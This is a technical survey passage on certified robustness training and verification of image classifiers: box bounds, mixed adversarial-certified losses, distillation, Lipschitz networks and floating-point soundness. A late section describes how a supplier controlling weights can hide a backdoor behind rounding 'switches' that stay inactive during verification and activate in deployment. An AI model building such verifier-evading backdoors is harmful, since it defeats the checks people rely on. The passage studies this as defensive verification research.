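| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| Boxes | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At a radius of 2/255, COLT certified nine percentage points more than box training, although box bounds on its network were about a hundred times too wide. A network therefore doesn't need tight box bounds to be certified at this radius, provided that a stronger verifier checks it after training. At 8/255, box training certified more than COLT.

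On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the share of training images that boxes could certify peaked at seven layers and fell in deeper networks. Making the network up to 16 times wider kept raising that share, with diminishing returns. On test images, doubling the width of the standard seven-layer network changed certified accuracy only slightly, from 55.9% to 56.2% at 2/255 and from 34.2% to 34.0% at 8/255.

The same idea applies to sequence models. Xie and Alanwar point out that their measure of looseness is the inverse of a version of propagation tightness. Layers such as Mamba's multiply the state by non-negative numbers at each step, so the sign condition holds from one step to the next.

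Propagation tightness explains how such a crude bound can end up nearly exact and why standard accuracy suffers, but not why tighter relaxations do worse, since training with zonotopes or linear bounds also adapts the network to the bound.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bends in the loss are why tight relaxations train worse networks, then removing them should let tight relaxations train better ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over nearby settings, drawn from a normal distribution. As long as the original loss doesn't grow too fast, the averaged loss has derivatives of every order, so it has no jumps or bends. In the one-neuron example, CROWN's bound then decreases gradually around w = 0 instead of dropping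 suddenly.

The exact average is out of reach for a real network, so they estimated its gradient in two ways:

- PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration) adds random noise to the weights, subtracts the same noise, and compares the two losses. It combines many such comparisons into a direction for the next step. It never differentiates the bound.
- RGS (randomised gradient smoothing) averages the ordinary gradients at a few noisy copies of the weights. Two copies were enough.

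The first experiment used PGPE on networks with only 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. A complete verifier, MN-BaB, measured the certified accuracy of every network:

| Dataset and radius | Boxes, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Boxes, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
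| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

Box training gave the best result in all four comparisons with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly was best in all four with PGPE, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Part of the reversal came from box training doing worse with PGPE. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained weights, where box bounds are extremely loose, and this may have put box training at a disadvantage. At the two larger radii, box training with ordinary gradients still gave the best result in the table.

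PGPE needs no gradient of the bound, so it can also train with α-CROWN, which optimises its slopes. On an MNIST network with 1,100 parameters, at a radius of 0.1, PGPE training reached 85.2% with α-CROWN and 85.0% with DeepPoly. Ordinary box training reached 82.5%, and DeepPoly with ordinary gradients reached 68.5%.

RGS made it possible to train larger networks. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 parameters at 2/255, DeepPoly with RGS certified 54.9%, compared with 45.4% for box training and 53.8% for the best tuned method that mixes box bounds with adversarial examples. But DeepPoly with ordinary gradients reached 53.2%, so most of the advantage over box training did not come from smoothing. On MNIST at 0.1, RGS raised DeepPoly from 96.0% to 97.2%, while box training reached 95.8%.

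It is also unclear which problem RGS fixes. A step function has zero gradient on both sides of the step, so averaging gradients at nearby points gives no information about the step. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS cannot, in general, find the minimum of a discontinuous loss. It may succeed because it evens out the bends, or because adding noise to the weights has some other benefit.

### What remains unexplained

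The paradox mostly disappears at small radii, where tight relaxations can match or beat boxes, at least on small networks, and smoothing improves them further. It remains unresolved at large radii. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS reached 25.3% certified accuracy, well below the 29.1% of box training. When Balauca and colleagues started DeepPoly with RGS from the box-trained weights instead, it reached 29.3%. On MNIST at 0.3, the same change raised certified accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7%, one point above box training alone.

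Box training evidently helps at large radii in a way that a smoother loss does not, and Balauca and colleagues suspect that the regularisation itself is the reason. A large ball leaves many neurons unstable, and the strong regularisation from box bounds may keep verification feasible, even if robustness alone would not require it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of regularisation.

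Unequal tuning is another possible explanation, because researchers have spent years improving box training. In the comparison by Jovanović and colleagues, box training ran for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, while zonotope training ran for 240 and used random projections to save computation. The MNIST comparison was fairer, with 200 epochs and thorough tuning for every relaxation, but the 74.0% for boxes on the fully connected network was the best of ten random seeds. The average was 70.7%, practically the same as the 70.5% for the CROWN-IBP bound, which was a single result. On the convolutional network, boxes averaged 86.1% and still scored higher than the other relaxations. Changing the starting weights, the optimiser or the amount of training data left the ranking broadly the same, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gaps of 15 points or more.

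Uneven tuning could explain smaller gaps between methods. Kaulen and colleagues found that once they tuned all methods in the same way, recent progress looked much smaller, especially at larger radii. Their search covered only methods built on boxes, so it doesn't show how much the same tuning would help DeepPoly.

Computing time also matters. Going by the reported time per epoch, training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with DeepPoly and RGS takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for boxes. RGS only doubles the time, and DeepPoly accounts for the rest of the increase. The largest network Balauca and colleagues trained this way had 1.25 million parameters and certified 59.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. A network of 17 million parameters, too large for DeepPoly training, certified 56.0% when trained with boxes alone and 63.2% with the best mixed method.

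Boxes therefore remain the standard choice for computing training bounds. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls them the most successful option and attributes their success to the smoothness and continuity of the loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that all recent state-of-the-art methods are based on them.

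## Combining adversarial examples with certified bounds in training

A robustness proof depends only on the network's final weights, not on how it was trained. The training loss can therefore underestimate the worst-case loss, as long as a verifier can handle the resulting network. Most of the strongest recent methods combine adversarial examples with certified bounds in a loss that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case. They then use a complete verifier to prove robustness.

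Training on adversarial examples alone or certified bounds alone does not work well. De Palma trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples at a radius of 2/255. It reached 88.2% standard accuracy and withstood AutoAttack, a widely used collection of strong attacks, on 73.3% of the test images, but a complete verifier proved it robust on only 1.2% of the first 500. IBP training, with the short schedule of Shi and colleagues, reached 52.9% certified accuracy at this radius but only 66.8% standard accuracy.

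De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, combined adversarial examples with certified bounds to train a network that reached 80.1% standard accuracy. CROWN's quick bounds certify 51.4% of the test images on this network, and a complete verifier certifies 63.2%. At the larger perturbation radius of 8/255, the complete verifier certifies less than one percentage point more than CROWN on a network trained the same way. The complete verifier's case splitting can make up for looser bounds, but mainly at small radii.

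### Attacks inside relaxed sets: COLT and TAPS

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev published in 2020, attacks the network's hidden layers as well as its input. It trains the network in stages:

1. Train the whole network on ordinary adversarial examples.
2. Freeze the first layer, and compute a zonotope that contains everything this layer can output for inputs in the ball.
3. Run PGD inside the zonotope to find a point where the rest of the network has a high loss, and train the rest of the network on that point.
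4. Freeze the next layer as well, and repeat with the zonotope after it.

In the two-neuron example, the zonotope after the ReLUs contains the point a₁ = a₂ = 1.5. No input produces this point, but it gives a margin of −0.5, so a verifier that uses zonotopes cannot prove the network robust. COLT uses PGD to find such points and trains the later layers to classify them correctly. Its training loss is not a sound bound, because PGD may miss a worse point in the same zonotope.

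According to De Palma and colleagues, methods of this kind improved on earlier certified training at small radii but did worse elsewhere. COLT's results in the previous section fit this pattern.

TAPS divides the network into two parts. Box analysis bounds the outputs of the first part, and PGD searches within those bounds for a point where the second part has a high loss. Box analysis overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly offset each other. For example, if the second part subtracts a neuron from itself, the result is always 0. PGD computes 0, but box analysis gives a wider range because it treats the two terms as independent.

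TAPS keeps training the first part of the network, whereas COLT freezes it. TAPS passes the gradient at the point the attack finds back to the bounds of the box, so the first part learns to produce boxes in which the attack is less effective.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

SABR, the method of *Certified Training* (2022), also uses boxes, but only on a small part of the ball. It first runs an attack, then places a box of radius λε around the resulting input, where λ is between 0 and 1. If the box extends outside the ball, SABR shifts it inwards. It then computes the certified loss for this box alone. Setting λ = 0 gives adversarial training, and λ = 1 gives IBP training.

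Suppose the attack on the two-neuron example ends at the corner (1, 1), and λ = ½. The small box then contains the inputs with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Box analysis bounds a₁ by 2 and a₂ by 1 there, so the margin is at least −0.5. This bound gives a loss of 0.97, which is between the true worst-case loss of 0.47 and the certified loss of 1.70 for the whole ball.

The small box covers a quarter of the ball here. For a CIFAR-10 image with the same λ, it would cover only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the ball, so the loss gives no direct information about nearly all of it. The small box is useful because it contains the attack's input, where the loss is likely to be high, and because each neuron's interval is narrower, which makes the bounds tighter.

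SABR can also multiply the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which shrinks the intervals further and shifts the emphasis towards the attack.

SABR improved results at small radii far more than at large ones. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its published network had 79.2% standard and 62.8% certified accuracy, 12 and 10 points higher than IBP training with the short schedule. At 8/255, it gained only 3.4 points in standard and 0.2 in certified accuracy. The later method STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box. It improved some results further, but is more complicated and takes more computation.

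### Weighted averages of two losses

De Palma and colleagues suspected that the details of these methods mattered less than a feature they found in SABR, namely that one number moves its loss continuously from the adversarial loss to the certified loss. They call such a loss expressive. For a parameter α between 0 and 1, an expressive loss must

- equal the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1;
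- lie between the two for every other α;
- rise continuously as α rises.

To test the idea, they designed three very simple expressive losses. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, averages the losses themselves:

α × (certified loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss).

CC-IBP (CC stands for convex combination) averages the margins instead. It adds α times the box lower bound to (1 − α) times the margin at the attack's input, then computes the cross-entropy from the sum. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses and exponentiates the average.

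In the two-neuron example, with α = 0.5 and an attack that finds the true worst case, the losses are:

| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.47 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.90 |
| CC-IBP | 0.97 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.09 |
| Certified | 1.70 |

All three mixed losses exceed the true worst-case loss here, but this is not guaranteed. With α = 0.1 and an attack that stops early at (0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.35, below the true worst-case loss of 0.47.

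A small α protects standard accuracy because it weakens the incentive to simplify the network. In the version of the example with an adjustable weight s on x₂, the true smallest margin is always 0.5 but the box bound is 0.5 − 2s, which gives IBP training a reason to remove x₂. The averaged margin in CC-IBP is

(1 − α) × 0.5 + α × (0.5 − 2s) = 0.5 − 2αs.

Removing x₂ raises this by 2 when α is 1, but only by 0.02 when α is 0.01. If x₂ helps classify even a few other training examples, the network will probably keep it.

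The tuned values of α differ greatly between radii. On CIFAR-10, CC-IBP uses 0.01 and MTL-IBP uses 0.004 at 2/255, while both use 0.5 at 8/255. The certified loss therefore changes adversarial training only slightly at 2/255 but makes up half the objective at 8/255, where the networks also lose much more standard accuracy.

De Palma and colleagues found that all three losses matched or beat the more elaborate methods, which supports their view that a tunable balance matters more than the exact formula. They also found that, for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, the value of α that best approximated the true worst-case loss did not always give the best network. This makes sense if the best loss depends on the verifier. A stronger verifier can work with looser bounds, so training can use a smaller α and keep more accuracy.

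The attacks used in training can be weak. Most of the experiments used a single gradient step from a random starting point. For CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 2/255, the attack took eight steps and searched a ball with 2.1 times that radius.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 are meant to transfer some of that accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and is trained first, on adversarial examples alone.

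CC-Dist, which De Palma published in February 2026, adds an imitation term to the CC-IBP loss. The term compares the student network's features (the outputs of its last hidden layer) with the teacher's. For each student feature, it forms an interval by taking a weighted average of the feature's value at the attack's input with each of its two box bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature to the farther end of the interval.

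If an attack on the two-neuron example ends at (1, 0), both features equal 1 there, and each has box bounds of 0 and 2. With α = 0.5, each interval is [0.5, 1.5]. If the teacher's feature is 1.2, the end of the interval farther from it is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.7² = 0.49. Moving the student's interval towards the teacher's value or narrowing it can reduce the penalty.

The table gives averages over six training runs:

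| Dataset and radius | Standard, CC-IBP | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

The gains are modest but consistent, except in certified accuracy at 8/255, where the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Adding the same kind of term to SABR and MTL-IBP also raised standard accuracy at the small radii. However, a more accurate teacher can still produce a worse student. On TinyImageNet, a teacher with a different architecture was almost four points more accurate than the usual one, but its student was worse on both measures.

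AD-CERT, the method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), trains the student to imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. It starts from MTL-IBP and replaces the adversarial loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the teacher's probabilities at the original image and the student's at the attacked image are.

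In the adversarial term, ordinary cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the margin grows, whereas the divergence is smallest at a finite margin. With two classes, that margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's class probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and the other 10%, the student's best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. The adversarial term is also no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT doesn't satisfy the definition of an expressive loss.

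The attacked images are essential. In a test without any certified loss, a CIFAR-10 student that imitated its teacher only on original images kept just 0.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.5% for the teacher. A student that imitated the teacher on attacked images kept 41.6%.

The next table compares the two methods, with standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The last two columns come from an experiment in which both methods used the same teacher and the settings chosen for AD-CERT.

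| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, main result | CC-Dist, De Palma's result | AD-CERT, shared settings | CC-Dist, shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.2% / 65.1% | 81.6% / 64.6% | 79.2% / 65.2% | 81.0% / 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.7% / 35.8% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 53.5% / 35.6% | 54.3% / 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.1% / 28.2% | 43.8% / 27.9% | 41.4% / 27.7% | 43.8% / 23.6% |

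With shared settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is up to 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's. This probably exaggerates its advantage, since CC-Dist also falls well below the result De Palma reported, and the paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. The main results instead suggest a trade-off, with AD-CERT up to half a point higher in certified accuracy and CC-Dist 1.4 to 3.7 points higher in standard accuracy.

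### How much of the progress was tuning

Every method has many settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weights on different losses. Researchers usually tuned their own method carefully and copied older results from the literature. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the main methods in one software library, with systematic tuning and the same kind of verification for all. Almost all of them beat their published results, and the advantage of the newer methods shrank considerably. The certified networks also made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that the methods have common limitations.

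*CTBENCH* still reported one network per method and benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues point out that it tuned for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered standard accuracy considerably. They instead compared whole curves showing the trade-off between the two. A network is on such a curve, called a Pareto front, if no other network found is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

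For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 trials. Verifying all 300 networks completely would have taken too long, so the search used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

This table shows one network from each retuned curve, with standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it:

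| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, published | CIFAR-10, 2/255, retuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255, retuned | TinyImageNet, 1/255, published | TinyImageNet, 1/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% | 52.6% / 35.1% | 25.9% / 17.9% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% / 54.0% | 76.8% / 59.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 25.6% / 17.9% | 32.4% / 20.7% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 28.9% / 20.5% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
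| MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 80.0% / 64.0% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 37.6% / 26.1% | 39.8% / 30.5% |

The older methods improved a great deal, partly from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified loss, which later work had dropped. Kaulen and colleagues found this shift crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. For CROWN-IBP, the best final weight on the linear bounds was high at a radius of 2/255 and near zero at 8/255. This fits the earlier evidence that tighter relaxations help training only at small radii.

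Mixing in adversarial examples still gives a clear advantage at the small radii, where SABR and MTL-IBP beat the older methods on both standard and certified accuracy. SABR tends to have the highest standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and their certified accuracies in the table are within a point of each other. Plain IBP had already reached 35.0% certified accuracy at that radius in 2021, so later methods have mostly improved standard accuracy.

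Retuning also weakens the case for distillation on TinyImageNet. The retuned MTL-IBP network has about the same standard accuracy as AD-CERT's main result, and its certified accuracy is 2.3 points higher. Distillation might also benefit from equally thorough tuning.

All these figures are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new curves were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but one would also expect a drop if tuning on the test set had inflated the original results.

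When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the accuracies reached half a percentage point. AD-CERT's lead over earlier ReLU methods averages 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Lipschitz networks at large radii

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from a different kind of network, one whose class scores are all 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ distance. This means that no score ever changes by more than the input does. A perturbation of radius ε can therefore change each score by at most ε and each margin between two scores by at most 2ε. The network is robust at any input where all its margins exceed 2ε, and one ordinary run of the network is enough to check this.

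For ordinary networks, multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a similar bound. In the two-neuron example, both affine layers can stretch by a factor of 2, so the rival's score can rise by 4 and the lower bound on the margin is −1.5, no better than the bound from boxes. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this problem because it is designed so that no layer stretches its input.

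SortNet, the strongest network of this kind for ℓ∞ perturbations, replaces the usual neurons with ones that add a bias to every input, take absolute values, sort them, and compute a weighted sum with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If every input changes by at most ε, so does every sorted value, and so does the weighted sum.

| Dataset and radius | Standard, SortNet | Standard, CC-Dist | Certified, SortNet | Certified, CC-Dist |
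|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.7% | 81.6% | 56.9% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.8% | 55.1% | 40.4% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.7% | 43.8% | 18.2% | 27.9% |

At a radius of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is almost five points higher than CC-Dist's, and their standard accuracy is nearly the same. De Palma notes that extra generated training images can improve SortNet's results, and suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

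Better verification cannot close this gap, because the CC-Dist network itself is not robust enough. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 36.8%, only 1.3 points above its certified accuracy, so nearly every image it classifies robustly is already certified. Its adversarially trained teacher reaches 41.6% under AutoAttack, barely more than the share of images that SortNet certifies.

SortNet falls far behind at the smaller radii. One likely reason is that its limit on how fast scores can change applies to every input and at every radius, while a ReLU network's scores only have to be stable near the images it classifies.

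On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255, the ranking is similar to that on TinyImageNet:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| CROWN-IBP | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| SortNet | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| SABR | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Exp-IBP | 22.7% | 13.3% |
| CC-Dist | 28.2% | 14.0% |

Certified accuracy has more than doubled since the first IBP result, but the best network still misclassifies over 70% of the unperturbed images. CC-Dist's teacher, which has the same architecture, reaches 40.3% standard accuracy.

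### Current networks and the cost of proving them robust

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, built from six networks that Kaulen had trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN ran on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
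|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7 layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 layers, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The first network is trained without a teacher, yet it has higher standard and certified accuracy than either distillation method reported at 2/255. Its standard accuracy is about the same as that of the ordinarily trained network in Gowal and colleagues' 2018 comparison, but that network was not a strong classifier by current standards.

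Timeouts make the certified accuracies at 2/255 hard to interpret. If every undecided image were robust, the first network would reach 72.6% and the wide one 74.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is nearly six points lower. The 658 timeouts on the first network alone used about 183 hours of computing time.

Verification now often takes longer than training. De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 30 hours on one GPU, compared with 4.5 hours to train the student and less than one hour to train the teacher. The CC-IBP network is less accurate but easier to verify, taking about 20 hours. Verifying CC-Dist on the 50,000 test images of the reduced ImageNet would take an estimated two weeks.

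Much of the time spent on verification adds little. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours and left the same networks on the trade-off curve. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that take little computation to verify, rather than raise certified accuracy through longer time limits.

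## What a certificate guarantees about a deployed network

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network runs on hardware that rounds the result of almost every operation. The verifier is also a program, and it may mishandle rounding or contain bugs. Even a correct proof covers only the specified property.

### Rounding can break a proved property

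Most networks compute in single precision, a 32-bit floating-point format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ it can represent only even integers, so 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. Double precision uses 64 bits and keeps 53 digits, so it cannot represent odd integers above 2⁵³.

A small addition to the two-neuron example makes rounding break a proof. Let B = 2²⁴ + 2, and add a second hidden layer that computes

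h₁ = ReLU(a₁ + B) and h₂ = ReLU(a₂ + B).

The rival's score becomes h₁ + h₂ − 2B. Over the real numbers this still equals a₁ + a₂, because both new ReLUs are always active. The smallest margin is therefore still 0.5, and a complete verifier proves the network robust. In single precision, however, the input (1, 0) gives a₁ = a₂ = 1, and 1 + B lies halfway between two representable numbers. The standard rounding rule rounds it to B + 2. The rival's score is then 4 instead of 2, so the margin is −1.5 and the network misclassifies an input that the proof covers.

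Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to show that rounding can make complete verifiers issue false certificates. They searched for inputs whose distance to the decision boundary was almost exactly ε, where a tiny rounding error could change the verifier's answer, and found counterexamples to certificates from two verifiers.

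An incomplete verifier can also issue false certificates for a network run in floating point, even though its loose bounds leave some slack. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a Lipschitz certifier, which certifies an input at radius ε if every margin exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the margins can change. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked correctness proof. Murray still found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. They occurred only at Euclidean radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii, a search around the certified test images found none.

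Murray then changed the weights in much the same way as in the example. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. Standard accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

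Rounding therefore seems to be a minor problem for honestly trained networks in single precision, but it becomes a serious one if the supplier wants the network to pass verification and fail afterwards.

### Outward rounding and the order of operations

An interval analysis can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that each interval contains both the exact result and the result the hardware would return. DeepZ used this outward rounding, and Murray counts DeepZ and DeepPoly among the few verifiers that are sound for floating-point networks. Most others, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

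Outward rounding has a gap, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example in double precision:

| Order of addition | Result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

If the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed network in the first, the network's result lies outside the verifier's interval. This can easily happen when the verifier runs on a CPU and the network on a GPU, since they may add in different orders.

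An attacker can exploit such differences. The expression (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, so it can serve as a switch that keeps a harmful component of the network off during verification and turns it on in deployment. Other switches detect the order of addition. In experiments from 2025, networks with such backdoors misled every verifier tested. As with Murray's altered networks, the attacker has to control the weights.

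A verifier can close the gap by using bounds that hold for every order of summation. When n numbers are added in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the numbers in the table, this error is about 2, so the bounds are roughly [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which covers both results. Szász reports two verifiers that handle any order, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and describes them as the only ones able to bound these backdoors. In February 2026, the work was still being prepared for publication.

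### What it costs to cover rounding errors

Murray also built a certifier that is sound for floating-point networks. A larger value of L would not be enough, because rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The certifier instead subtracts the rounding errors separately and requires

margin − Lε − (rounding error at x⁰) − (largest rounding error in the ball) > 0.

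It can bound both errors from the weights alone, or compute tighter bounds by running the network once in double precision. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly. EMNIST-Balanced contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes.

| Network | Murray, real numbers | Murray, single precision | Murray, with the double-precision run | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, single precision |
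|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 54.5% | 0.7% |

GPUPoly loses more because it adds a rounding term for every multiplication, and these terms grow with each layer. Its losses are understated here because Murray used a configuration that omits part of the rounding. However, Murray's certifier has an advantage on these networks because their training kept L small.

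Neither tool lost any certificates in double precision, but neither could certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a problem because hardware accelerators increasingly use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Murray's theory also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately, so it does not yet cover chips that fuse several operations into one.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Software verifiers can model the exact behaviour of floating-point instructions in C programs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks of 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer to each problem in advance, by construction or exhaustive testing. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts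 on 11% of the problems, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. None could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

The results have improved over the years, and an earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024. But these tools cannot yet replace verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic, so a user has to choose between an idealised proof about a large network and a faithful one about a very small piece of code.

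### Finding bugs in verifiers

A bug can make a verifier report that it has proved a false property. Ordinary benchmarks rarely expose such errors, because nobody knows the right answer to the hard problems. A reported proof may be wrong even if no tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) gets around this by training networks to have known counterexamples that standard attacks miss. If a verifier outputs a proof for one of these problems, it must be wrong. The benchmark has 206 of them, mixed with 260 ordinary ones so that tools cannot distinguish the two kinds, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version of it for the 2025 competition. The networks are small, and a stronger attack might find the hidden counterexamples, which could let a verifier with unsound bounds pass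 the test.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems whose answers follow from a mathematical argument. Problems where robustness is certain can reveal when a verifier reports a false counterexample or fails to prove something true. Tests of five leading verifiers revealed several issues with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug.

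Tolerances also caused trouble in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a small amount. But allowing inputs slightly outside the ball changes the problem, and a network may be robust on the ball but not on a slightly larger one. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right. Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026:

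- The input must satisfy the original constraints exactly.
- The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime.
- If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof receives the 150-point penalty.
- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

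This makes the verdicts reproducible, but the reference program rounds too, so a borderline counterexample may be valid in that program but not over the real numbers. The penalty also applies only if somebody finds a counterexample, so a false proof that no other tool refutes earns full points.

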